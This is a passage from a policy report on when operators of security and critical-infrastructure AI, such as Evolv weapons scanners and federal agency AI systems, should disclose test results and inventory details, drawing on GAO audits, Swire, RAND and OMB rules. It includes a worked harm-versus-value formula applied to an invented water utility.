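| False alarms | about 43,800 | 118 |
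| False alarms per 100 scans | about 23 | 4.29 |
| Guns found, not counting officers' | 24 | 0 |
| Knives found | 139 | 12 |

The false-positive rates in news reports, 85% for the hospital and 4.29% for the subway, aren't directly comparable. The hospital's figure is the share of alarms that were false, while the subway's is the share of scans that set off a false alarm. About 23% of the hospital's scans set off a false alarm. About 91% of the subway's alarms were false, assuming that the 118 false alarms and the 12 knives were all the alarms there were. The scanners did raise fewer false alarms per scan in the subway, but it's impossible to say why, because they have several sensitivity settings and Hell Gate could not establish which one the hospital had used.

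The Legal Aid Society called the subway pilot "objectively a failure". The figures support that judgement on value for money, since officers stopped about ten people needlessly for every knife they found. They don't show how well the scanners detect weapons. The pilot found no guns in 2,749 scans, which could mean that the scanners missed them or that nobody was carrying one. Measuring what a scanner misses requires a controlled test in which the testers know who is armed.

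The police also left out much of what a voter would need. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, their four-sentence statement did not say how long each screening took, how many officers the machines needed or how many riders refused. The police would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal. None of this information would help an attacker, except perhaps the number of officers.

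The city was also inconsistent about disclosure. Its hospitals released the results of their Evolv trial, but the police refused Hell Gate's request for similar figures from a 2022 trial of the same machine at City Hall, saying the figures "would reveal non-routine techniques and procedures".

### What happened to the scanner's sales

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners, which were then in more than 800 schools in 40 states. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, after which either half of its alarms were false or half of its scans set off false alarms (the FTC's summary is unclear on which).

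Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them. It also let some schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv replied that the FTC had objected to past marketing and had not challenged the product's "core efficacy".

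According to Evolv (2025), only five of the 65 eligible schools and districts cancelled, and four of the others bought more scanners. The company was still adding customers in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that the market drops a bad product once disclosure exposes it. The schools may have been satisfied, or they may have valued the scanners as a deterrent. Some may not have wanted to explain to parents why they were removing a security measure. It isn't clear from the figures which explanation is right, but they suggest that publishing test results affects new decisions, such as whether a city should start a subway programme, more than it affects purchases that people have already made and defended.

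### Checking what an agency says it uses

Federal AI inventories have given the public some basic facts. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported, for example, that law enforcement was the most common use of AI at DHS in 2025. But agencies write their own entries, which can be wrong.

In February 2024 GAO published a check of the cybersecurity part of the DHS AI inventory. DHS officials told the auditors that one of the two entries, Automated Scoring and Feedback, was not AI. FedScoop's *DHS's initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn't AI* describes it as a predictive model for sharing information about cyber threats. DHS reviewed entries before listing them but never confirmed that they described AI.

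The auditors then compared the remaining entry, Automated PII Detection, with 11 practices from GAO's framework for accountable AI. The tool looks for personal information in cyber-threat reports so that DHS does not share it unnecessarily. DHS had fully carried out four of the practices and five to varying degrees. It had not documented where the tool's development data came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. GAO made eight recommendations, and DHS had carried out all of them by January 2025. Each part of the department now has a manager responsible for the accuracy of its entries.

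A sample of two entries, one of them wrong, is far too small to estimate how much of the whole list was wrong. GAO's wider review in December 2023 is better evidence. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it analysed.

The DHS case was only partly a gain from disclosure. The public list gave the auditors a specific claim to check, and the public learned from the published audit that the claim was false. But the auditors found this out by asking officials, which an ordinary reader of the list could not have done. GAO's March 2026 audit of the IRS shows more clearly how much auditors can see that the public cannot. The agency's internal inventory had 126 active uses of AI, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or research exempt from publication. The auditors could read all the entries. They also found AI tools for building criminal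 cases that were missing even from the internal list, and a tool for spotting possible insider threats that the IRS had begun in November 2022 but did not list until June 2025.

### Learning from other operators

Engineers from the American Water Works Association were able to visit the Hwaseong water plant and learn from its operators because the Korean company had made its AI project public. It is harder to establish whether any American utility then bought a better system or avoided a bad one, and good evidence of such gains is scarce.

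New York provides a clearer example of operators failing to learn. One public hospital had seven months of data showing that more than one visitor in four set off the scanner. Two years later the city announced a new trial of the same company's product, and the mayor cited hospitals as satisfied users. The data had been available inside the city government all along, but nobody there had the job of passing it on, and reporters ended up doing it instead.

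Other schools could also have learned from the stabbing. The school where it happened had found that a higher setting on its scanner caused many more false alarms. Any other school with the same scanner faced the same trade-off and would have benefited from knowing about it beforehand.

### How far the principle carries over to AI

Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers when the secret is small and easy to replace and the designer can repair a flaw once somebody finds it. Neither condition holds reliably for AI in critical systems.

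A scanner or face-matching model has no equivalent of a cipher key, which a garrison can change overnight. Its owner wants to hide the inputs that the model gets wrong, but those depend on the whole model, which the owner can't change so quickly. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code without making the rest of the program worse, whereas the only quick remedy for the scanners reduced one kind of error by increasing another. When the school raised the sensitivity, false alarms increased. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to detect more knives, but by its own account some knives would still get through, and the setting would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

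Industrial equipment adds further delay. A utility may have to wait until it can take a pump out of service before updating its controller, and someone must check that the new version behaves safely. If the flaw is in the model, the supplier first has to retrain and retest it. Until the fix is installed, publishing the flaw would leave the plant exposed. Some writers cited by Hall and colleagues therefore think AI should follow the norms of biosecurity, where people are much more cautious about publishing dangerous findings because the weaknesses are so hard to fix.

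Hall and colleagues also note that in ordinary software, the design is separate from the private data that passes through it, so a company can publish the design without the data. But a trained model absorbs its data, so publishing the model can expose personal records. Many AI systems also optimise a score that stands in for the real goal. If the score becomes public, people can game it and the system becomes less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security.

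These differences weaken the case for publishing a model's particular failures. But secrecy also delays defenders' response. NCS4's testers had recorded the missed knives in early 2022, but the school in the FTC's complaint raised its scanner's sensitivity only after the stabbing that October. Evolv says it tells customers about the system's limitations, and it is not clear what this school knew. A school that knew about them could have searched bags by hand without waiting for a better model. Most defenders have some such option, even when the AI can't be fixed soon. A utility can keep a person watching the network, or narrow the range of pump settings a model may choose.

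People on the spot can also see some of what secrecy about performance hides from others. S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York privacy group, and IPVM watched Evolv scanners at five tourist attractions and a bowling alley. One in four visitors set off a false alarm, rising to 54% on a rainy day, and guards routinely ignored the alarms or made only a cursory check. An attacker in the same queue would also have noticed how the guards responded, while parents, voters and buyers elsewhere remained uninformed.

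Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to AI as advice to designers, who should make a plant safe even if its enemies know how the model works. But it doesn't require the owner to publish every weakness. The stronger lesson from computer security is that defenders need to hear about flaws early, and they can often be told before the public is.

### Which gains need publication to everyone

Operators can privately share most of what they learn. A neighbouring utility considering the invented waterworks' system needs the test report far more than the waterworks' customers do, and the waterworks can share it under an agreement. Auditing also works largely through private access. Almost everything GAO learned at the IRS came from inside the agency, and publishing the 65 withheld entries would not have revealed the tools that nobody had listed.

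Private access works only if the right person controls it. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* offers the full test report, under non-disclosure, to security professionals with "direct responsibility for deployment" of the scanner, and Evolv evaluates each request. Journalists, parents, and independent experts who wanted to repeat the test would not qualify. A regulator with access to the knife results could have compared them with the advertising in 2022, if it had chosen to check. The press published the results that year, and the FTC filed its complaint two years later. The court order now lets the FTC demand Evolv's records but does not require the company to publish its tests, so future buyers still depend on the agency to check.

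Finding flaws falls somewhere in between. A regulator can appoint good testers, and for a model that is hard to repair this is probably safer than inviting everyone, but it can't appoint people nobody had thought of. Publication is most useful where many capable people would look and the maker can repair what they find, as with a cipher or widely used software, and least useful for a one-off industrial model.

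The case for full publication is clearest for voters, because they can't judge a decision on evidence that only a regulator has seen. The same is true for people whom a system has wrongly stopped or matched, who need to know that it exists before they can complain. Hall and colleagues argue that when people can't avoid a technology, they need some public reason to trust it, though not necessarily the technical detail. Almost nobody reads the engineering calculations for a bridge. Its users rely on certification and inspection, and they can find out that an inspector exists and whether the bridge passed. For a scanner, the equivalent would be publishing who tested it, its overall detection and false-alarm rates, its running costs and the inspector's conclusions. Access to the list of knives could be limited to the people who have to stop them.

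## Estimating the added harm of publishing an item

As with the scanner's test results, a single report can contain one fact worth publishing and another worth keeping back, so whoever decides what to release has to judge each item separately. Two American works from 2004 offer ways to do this. Peter Swire, a law professor, sorted disclosures by whom they help, and the research organisation RAND asked the same questions about hundreds of real datasets. Neither put a figure on the harm, but it can be estimated with a short formula.

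### Whom a disclosure helps

Computer-security specialists say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. The two slogans can't both be true everywhere. Swire, who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, resolves the conflict in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers give four cases, shown here with an example of each.

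| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the address of a waterworks | Open source: a flaw in popular software that its programmers can fix at once |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the route of a convoy | Information sharing: intrusions that a detector misses, when many utilities use it |

The added harm of publishing an item depends heavily on how often an attacker can try and what each attempt reveals. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the argument, describes a trespasser who falls into a pit covered with leaves. The pit works only once, because the trespasser's friends then know where it is, unless the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones. A burglar, however, can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

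Anyone can test the water utility's billing chatbot repeatedly and share the results, so its weaknesses probably wouldn't stay secret for long. The blind spots of its intrusion detector could stay secret for years, provided that alarms go quietly to staff and intruders never learn what triggered them.

In an exchange with Swire (Aitel 2004, in *Security & Obscurity*), the security specialist Dave Aitel pointed out that attackers can run their own copy of a program as often as they like. Swire answered that this fails when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. An outsider can't experiment on the waterworks' pump controller, but if the exact product and version are published, they may be able to buy the same one and practise on it before attacking.

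*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that the model ranks each effect only as high or low. That is enough to decide the convoy case, but not whether to publish the supplier's name, which helps both attackers and defenders a little.

Swire's 2006 article added the motives of the organisation that holds the information. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he separated security motives for hiding or disclosing something from competitive ones. Either can lead an organisation to disclose more or less than would be best for everyone. For example, a supplier may hide its failure rate to avoid helping burglars or to protect its sales.

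### RAND's count of map data

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and other location data from their websites. The government's mapping agency for defence and intelligence commissioned RAND to examine whether such data would really help an attacker. The resulting study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), proposed three filters to use in order:

1. Is the information useful for choosing, locating or planning an attack on a target?
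2. Can attackers get it elsewhere, including by going to look?
3. Do the security benefits of restricting it outweigh the costs to everyone else who uses it?

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, at 30 agencies, that published geographic data. They picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive details about critical sites. Specialists who had worked through a series of hypothetical attacks ranked each dataset's usefulness to an attacker, and the team looked for the same facts in a sample of more than 300 non-federal sources.

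| Result | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

These shares match the counts, but one of RAND's breakdowns does not. RAND reports that 85.1% of the 36 useful datasets would help to locate a target, 26.6% to select one and 21.6% to plan the attack. None of those percentages gives a whole number of datasets out of 36, but all three do out of 241, a group that includes 205 datasets RAND had ranked as probably not useful. The breakdown is therefore a poor guide to what made the 36 useful.

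RAND searched for alternative sources of information about each site. For an oil platform off California, it found a scuba-diving magazine describing the currents around it, a geologists' tour with detailed photographs, and a television episode filmed on board. For a refinery in Pennsylvania, a security magazine had printed the number of guards. Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets since the attacks, and 35 of these ranked low or lower once RAND had allowed for other sources. The other four are those in the table. RAND could not open two of them because they were password-protected, so their rankings are less certain than the rest.

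RAND's finding that no dataset was essential is less reassuring than it seems. RAND called a dataset essential only if the attack was impossible without it, and attackers who can switch targets or weapons almost never depend on one dataset. The survey also took place after agencies had withdrawn some data, and they had kept much of their most sensitive material off the web even before 2001. However, the team deliberately chose suspicious-looking datasets, so the 5.7% it rated useful to attackers probably overstates the share of useful items among all federal map data.

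The bigger difficulty for AI is that a model's blind spots, unlike a refinery, can't be seen from the road. RAND made an exception for hidden weak points, such as an obscure choke point in a power grid, and found little detail about internal layouts and security practices in public sources. Publishing a system's purpose in a register is similar to publishing the refinery's address, but publishing a list of inputs that fool the system is much closer to revealing the choke point.

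RAND's third filter is the least developed. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) complains that officials get clear yes-or-no questions about a dataset's value to attackers but nothing comparable about its value to society. That is a little harsh, since RAND lists questions about who lives nearby, who uses the data and whether they have substitutes. But RAND offers no way to weigh the answers, and it concedes that researchers had made little progress measuring the benefits of open map data.

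Item-by-item review became widely used. A federal committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) turned it into a decision tree, with restrictions "commensurate with the assessed risk". The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025) still offered the tree to airports as a model. Wide use doesn't show that the method works, though. Testing it would require comparing what officials released and withheld with what attackers went on to use, and there is rarely a record of what attackers read. Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's count either.

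### The formula

The attacker's side of the question comes down to three quantities:

**yearly added harm = chance of an attempt × rise in its chance of success due to the item × loss**

The chance of an attempt is the probability that somebody attacks this system within a year. The loss is the harm a successful attack would cause, including repair costs, interrupted supply and injuries.

The middle term is the attack's chance of success with the item public minus its chance without it, in percentage points. The chance without it must reflect what attackers already know or could easily find out. Otherwise the utility would count risk from facts already in the supplier's brochure as risk from its register entry. This term covers RAND's first two filters, because an item adds nothing to the chance of success if it is useless to attackers or freely available elsewhere.

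The term is also a net figure, since publication may prompt defenders to act, so it can be negative. Shapiro and Siegel credit a series of GAO reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants with helping to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter security standards. The effect is likely to be larger for a weakness that many organisations share. *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*, by Johnston, describes a scoring system for such decisions, built at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 18 factors on which a high score favours disclosure. A weakness at one organisation gets no points for the number affected, and a weakness at more than 200 gets the maximum of 200 points. Johnston's example of a weakness at one organisation is an ice-cream shop whose manager forgets to lock the back door, where the sensible course is to tell the manager.

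Suppose that a successful attack on the invented water utility would cost $20 million and that the yearly chance of an attempt is 2%. Publishing an item that raises an attempt's chance of success by half a percentage point then adds 0.02 × 0.005 × $20 million, or $2,000, to the expected yearly loss. An item that raises it by ten points adds $40,000.

Some items also attract attackers, which raises the chance of an attempt above 2%. The extra harm is the increase in that chance, times the chance of success, times the loss. If attempts succeed one time in ten and a register entry raises the chance of an attempt from 2% to 2.1%, the extra harm is about $2,000 a year. Some of that harm is moved from elsewhere, because the attacker might otherwise have chosen another town.

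### Five items at the water utility

All the figures below are invented. The third column is calculated from the formula, and the fourth is a guess at what publication is worth to customers, other utilities and the press. The fail-safe test checked whether the fixed limits on the pumps hold when the AI issues a bad command, and we assume it found a fault that engineers haven't yet repaired. The last column gives the yearly chance of an attempt at which the harm would equal the public value and the decision would change.

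| Item | Rise in chance of success (points) | Added harm per year | Public value per year | Decision | Flips at an attempt chance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | 0.1 | $400 | $5,000 | Publish | 25% |
| Supplier's name | 0.5 | $2,000 | $6,000 | Publish | 6% |
| Exact version | 3 | $12,000 | $1,000 | Withhold | 0.17% |
| Site where it runs | 0.2 | $800 | $1,000 | Publish | 2.5% |
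| Result of the fail-safe test | 10 | $40,000 | $15,000 | Withhold | 0.75% |

The utility can be fairly confident in publishing the system's purpose and withholding its version. Attacks would have to become more than ten times as likely before it should withhold the purpose, or less than a tenth as likely before it should publish the version. The decision to publish the site is close. If an international crisis raised the chance of an attempt to 10%, the added harm would be five times larger for every item, and the utility should also withhold the supplier's name ($10,000) and the site ($4,000).

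The estimate can depend just as much on what attackers already know. The figure of 0.5 points for the supplier's name is based on the assumption that nobody has published it. Since the supplier has already named the utility in a brochure, the true rise may be nearer 0.05 points, or $200 a year, and the name would then stay public even at an attempt chance of 50%. Likewise, if the system's login page displays the version to anyone on the internet, withholding it from the contract achieves almost nothing, and it would be better to change the login page.

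Time matters most for the fail-safe test. If engineers need three months to repair the fault, publishing the result immediately exposes the plant for that period, at a cost of $10,000. Waiting costs $3,750, a quarter of the yearly public value. The utility should therefore repair the fault before publishing.

Before a test, the utility should commit to a timetable for publishing the result. If it publishes passes immediately and says nothing after a failure, attackers can infer the failure from its silence. Publishing every result three months after the test prevents this, because the utility is silent during that time whether it passed or failed.

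By contrast, the harm from publishing a supplier's name can last for years. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, discusses Kerckhoffs's distinction between keys and designs, and a supplier is more like a design because it is hard to replace. A utility can change a leaked password in minutes, but it may be tied to its supplier for ten years, and publishing the name adds $2,000 of harm in each of those years.

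### Why the items can't simply be added up

The exact version is harmless by itself, because "version 4.2" doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know the product. The supplier's name alone adds 0.5 points. If two officials each assessed one item and assumed that the other item was secret, their estimates would total 0.5 points, or $2,000 of harm a year. But the table's 3 points for the version assume that the name is already public. Publishing both items adds 3.5 points, or $14,000 a year, which is twice their combined public value of $7,000.

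Whether to publish the name therefore depends on what is already public. If the version is public, releasing the name adds the full $14,000 of harm for $6,000 of value, so the utility should withhold it. If neither is public, the utility should compare the possible combinations and choose the best. Publishing the name alone gains $4,000 a year, while publishing both loses $7,000.

Separate assessments can also go wrong in the other direction. If a contract and a brochure both name the supplier, the owner of each can truthfully argue that removing their document would change nothing. Both then stay up, even if removing them together would help. RAND noticed a version of this problem when some of the private and local sources that made federal data look replaceable turned out to have copied it from the federal government. Removing the original would come too late for data as widely distributed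 as street maps, but it might still help for a new dataset.

RAND's study did not cover harm from combining sources, although about 40% of the 70 datasets it ranked as having at least some significance were tools for analysing sites, often by joining several kinds of data. Shapiro and Siegel describe how Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, used public information in 2003 to map the fibre-optic network of the United States and find its choke points. His map would have interested terrorists, but it also showed cheap ways for companies to remove dangerous dependencies on one another. Valuing such a map requires estimating both effects for the whole map, because adding up what each public source contributed would miss them.

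### Guesses, catastrophes and blame

The most obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the probabilities. No utility has a reliable figure for the chance that someone will attack its pumps next year. Experiments can sometimes measure how much disclosure helps attackers. One found that announcing a defended image classifier helped them by at most about one percentage point, but most items will never be tested this way.

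An official who withholds the supplier's name without making an estimate has still, in effect, judged that its added harm exceeds its value. Using the formula lets others see and dispute that judgement. Precise figures are often unnecessary. The utility should publish the purpose and withhold the version whether the chance of an attempt is 1% or 5%. Close calls, such as whether to publish the site, matter less, because if the inputs are roughly right, the wrong choice costs a few hundred dollars a year.

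A worse danger is that officials will pick figures that give the answer they want. One safeguard is to use the same chance of an attempted attack and the same loss for every item at a site, and to have someone other than the item's owner set both figures. An official who wants to hide an embarrassing item then can't invent a special threat for it.

Catastrophic losses are harder to deal with because the utility has to estimate the chance of a catastrophic attempt separately from the chance of an ordinary one. Suppose a successful attack could poison a city and cost $20 billion. Applying the 2% chance of an ordinary attempt to that loss would put the added harm of stating the system's purpose at $400,000 a year, and the utility could not publish anything. If the chance of a catastrophic attempt is instead one in 100,000 a year, that risk adds $200 to the original $400. If it is one in 1,000,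 it adds $20,000 and the utility should withhold the purpose. The decision changes at about one in 4,300, and nobody can tell whether the chance for a waterworks is higher or lower than that.

The rise in the chance of success matters more here than the chance of an attempt. A state able to poison a city's water has other ways to learn that the pumps use AI, so the entry may add far less than 0.1 points to its chances. The attack would also have to get past the separate equipment that limits the pumps, and a sentence about the system's purpose would not help with that. This reasoning is much less reassuring for the fail-safe test, which concerns that equipment. Secrecy also carries a catastrophic risk, since a hidden fault in the limits may go unrepaired. When the possible loss is that large, fixing the fault comes first, whatever the utility decides about the document.

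Even a good estimate may not change what officials do. Everyone can see who released a document that attackers use, but probably nobody will ever know if a secret document would have helped a neighbouring utility avoid a bad purchase. RAND found that many security managers wanted to restrict data as much as possible even where this brought no security gain, partly because they worried about public confidence. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 homeland security officials, 67% reported that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had grown since 2000, and only five people reported a fall. The threat had also grown, so the survey doesn't prove that the labels were excessive. But Swire thought that agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. Aftergood (2011) argues that when the principles for classifying information are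 too broad to guide decisions, bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy tend to influence them.

Clearer guidance is part of the remedy, and a formula is at least clearer than "could help an adversary". The rest depends on who decides what to disclose and who is accountable for the decision. RAND wanted senior officials to weigh the claims impartially, because interested parties on either side might exaggerate. Cofone and Strandburg would not let the organisations concerned decide what to disclose. They would treat suspicious patterns in a system's published error rates as grounds for demanding an explanation and further disclosure. Herbert Lin, in a 2014 national security law journal article described by the Federation of American Scientists, wants to change the incentives that currently favour classifying too much.

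A simple start would be to require every refusal to state its estimated cost to the public. On the invented figures, a manager who withheld all five of the utility's items would avoid any blame but cost the public $8,800 a year compared with publishing the purpose, the supplier's name and the site. With that figure on the refusal, a regulator or a journalist could at least ask about it.

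## Public registers of AI use

The United States and the European Union both require registers of AI use but protect sensitive entries differently. American agencies must publish an entry unless they can justify withholding it, and are supposed to leave out only the sensitive details. The EU has decided in advance to put some categories, including police and border systems, in a section closed to the public. The American rules come closer to judging each item by the harm that disclosing it would add. But they rely on agencies to fill in the form properly, and in 2026 critics accused the Department of Homeland Security of using labels to avoid the form's hardest questions.

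### The American form

Each federal agency files its inventory twice. For 2025, OMB asked for the full version by 22 December and a public version on the agency's website by 28 January 2026. Agencies have to list AI that they are developing, buying, piloting or using, and anything they have retired since the previous year. This includes AI they built themselves and AI that is one feature of a larger product. An agency that isn't sure whether something counts should include it.

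The form has 32 possible fields. Nine apply only to "high-impact" uses that are already in full operation. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The table sorts the main fields into the three classes of information described earlier.

| Class of information | What the agency has to state |
|---|---|
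| Existence and purpose | Name of the use, office, stage of development, start date, the problem it should solve, expected benefits, outputs |
| Build and supply | Supplier, name of the system in its security approval, data used to train or test the model, link to any open-source code |
| Weaknesses (high-impact uses in operation only) | Whether the agency has tested the system, assessed its impact, obtained an independent review, set up monitoring, trained the operators, and provided a fail-safe and an appeal process |

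No field records a version number, a location or a test result. If a federal agency ran the invented waterworks, it would publish the pump system's purpose, the supplier's name and whether the pumps have a fail-safe, but not the exact version, the site or whether the fail-safe passed its test. Apart from the site, this matches the decisions that the invented figures supported.

The drawback is that readers learn whether a system was tested but not how well it performed. A face-matching tool that picks the wrong person once in a hundred searches can have the same entry as one that does so once in a million.

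Many entries are also very short. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, complain that the descriptions are typically one sentence long. They cite a Department of Energy project that is testing AI for controlling nuclear reactors, to respond to safety incidents automatically. Automatic control of reactors is an established practice, so the project may be less alarming than it sounds, but readers can't tell from the entry. One more sentence saying whether the tests involve a working reactor would be very useful to the public, with hardly any benefit to attackers.

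OMB lists 20 common kinds of AI use, such as transcribing meetings, drafting text, writing code and unlocking phones with a face scan. An agency can report each kind once for the whole organisation, because OMB considers it impracticable to list every copy of a commercial product. One of the 20 kinds is AI that manages security controls on information systems, so an agency can report that AI helps to protect its network without naming the product. The waterworks' intrusion detector would probably be reported this way, in a single line.

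High-impact uses can't be pooled this way, so an important security tool may get its own public entry while a minor one does not. Veterans Affairs has a high-impact entry for software that detects anomalies and acts on them automatically. According to Government Executive, the entry's title begins with the name Forescout, a company that sells network security products. Disclosing the supplier's name probably does little harm by itself, and an agency that thought otherwise could ask to withhold just that field. In all, 53 entries fall under cybersecurity, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

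Supplier names matter more once OMB has combined all the inventories into one file, because anyone can sort it by supplier. An attacker who finds a flaw in a product can look up which agencies use it. This helps little with Microsoft's Copilot, which appears in 102 entries and which an attacker would have guessed anyway, but it helps more with a small specialist supplier. The supplier column also has public uses. In 2026, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The inventory showed 25 uses of Anthropic's Claude models, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services, which gives anyone checking on the order a place to start. But the column is incomplete, and by Brookings' count, most entries give no details of how the agency developed or bought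 the system.

### What agencies may hide

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't file an inventory, and other agencies omit AI that is part of a national security system. The law defines these systems as ones used for intelligence work, military command, weapons or classified information, so a police agency can't omit a tool merely by calling its own work national security. Agencies also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for their own use or already influences decisions about individuals.

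Agencies report everything else to OMB on a form that asks whether to withhold the entry from the public. An agency can withhold it only if publication would conflict with the law or with government-wide policy. OMB's main example is the list of exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which cover information such as classified material, trade secrets and police techniques whose disclosure could help people evade the law. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest of the entry. Under this field-level withholding, an agency can't hide a system's purpose just because the supplier's identity is sensitive.

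OMB also bars agencies from withholding an entry just because the public never deals with the system, or to conceal inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. American rules on classifying documents contain a very similar list of prohibited reasons. OMB reviews the submissions, but readers can't see whether agencies obey its rules, because its guidance doesn't require agencies to tell the public how many entries they removed, or why.

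The guidance does require a count in one case, when an agency waives safeguards for a secret system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a high-impact system after deciding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification. If the system is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

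Suppose an agency hides three systems, and has waived one safeguard for the first, five for the second and none for the third. The public would learn that at least two secret systems exist and that one of them lacks five safeguards. A member of Congress could ask about that, but an attacker would not learn what the systems do or where they run. The public would not learn about the third system, because the rule counts only systems with waivers. Counting every hidden entry would add almost no security risk.

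The waiver rule covers more agencies than the inventory does. In OMB's table of deadlines, only the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting waivers, so on paper the Pentagon has to publish summaries of its waivers, although it doesn't have to list the systems they concern.

### How many uses, and how many are missing

The 3,611 entries for 2025 include 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Most entries don't describe AI in regular operation. AI Analytics counted 1,479 uses still being developed or bought, 1,040 in operation, 440 pilots and 314 that agencies had retired, which leaves 338 outside all four groups.

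News reports put the growth since 2024 at either 105% or 70%. Government Executive calculated 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported a similar count in *AI in Action*, with more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. Agencies later filed more entries, which brought the 2024 total to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The rise from that total is 69%, which FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* rounds up. The lower figure is better because it compares two complete lists.

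Even the 69% increase overstates the growth in the government's use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started reporting research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. Some of that increase also comes from better reporting. The Justice Department's 2024 list had 241 entries, a 1,507% increase according to its *AI Inventory*, so the 2023 list must have had 15. The department is very unlikely to have increased its use of AI sixteenfold in a year.

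The number of entries that agencies withheld is harder to establish. AI Analytics found 24 withheld entries in OMB's file, 15 of them from NASA and three from the Environmental Protection Agency. That is less than 1% of the list, but it is a minimum, because OMB compiles the file from inventories that agencies have already posted. An entry that an agency removed completely would not appear in it.

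Several agencies almost certainly removed some AI uses from their public inventories. The Justice Department has said that its inventory is incomplete and that it withheld some information because of legal restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, yet AI Analytics found no withheld entries among the department's 314. It also found none among the Treasury's 129, although the IRS, which is part of the Treasury, has 65 unpublished uses. An earlier inspector general's audit found that DHS had omitted 66 internally listed uses from its public inventory without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

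Outsiders can conclude little from such gaps, as the FBI's case shows. The Justice Department's public list for 2025 has 50 uses at the bureau, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. In August 2026 the bureau's top AI official said it had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The difference of 89 includes anything approved since the list appeared, and perhaps everyday tools and national security systems that don't need an entry, so it is not a count of secret systems. If the FBI published how many uses fell into each group, readers could tell ordinary growth from concealment, and criminals would learn nothing about any particular tool.

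### Blanks and errors

In 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories. Some entries lacked basic information, such as whether the AI use was in development or in operation, or whether the public could see the entry. GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. DHS sent the auditors its next inventory as proof of improvement, but they found that gaps remained.

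The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none close to full operation, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. With so few uses, the agency probably hid nothing important, but for years outsiders had no way to know that.

The most important gaps are in the fields on safeguards. Of the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics found 16 with an established appeal process and 78 where the agency was still working on one. Agencies answered that an appeal was not applicable for 34 and stated nothing for the other 317. They have to fill in these fields only for systems in full operation, so some of these blanks are allowed. But Brookings found that even among systems in full operation, more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

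Outsiders have to treat a blank field in a register as a sign that a safeguard might be missing, even though it may exist. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department may still be doing the same work, but she had much less confidence that it was.

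### The dispute over Homeland Security's inventory

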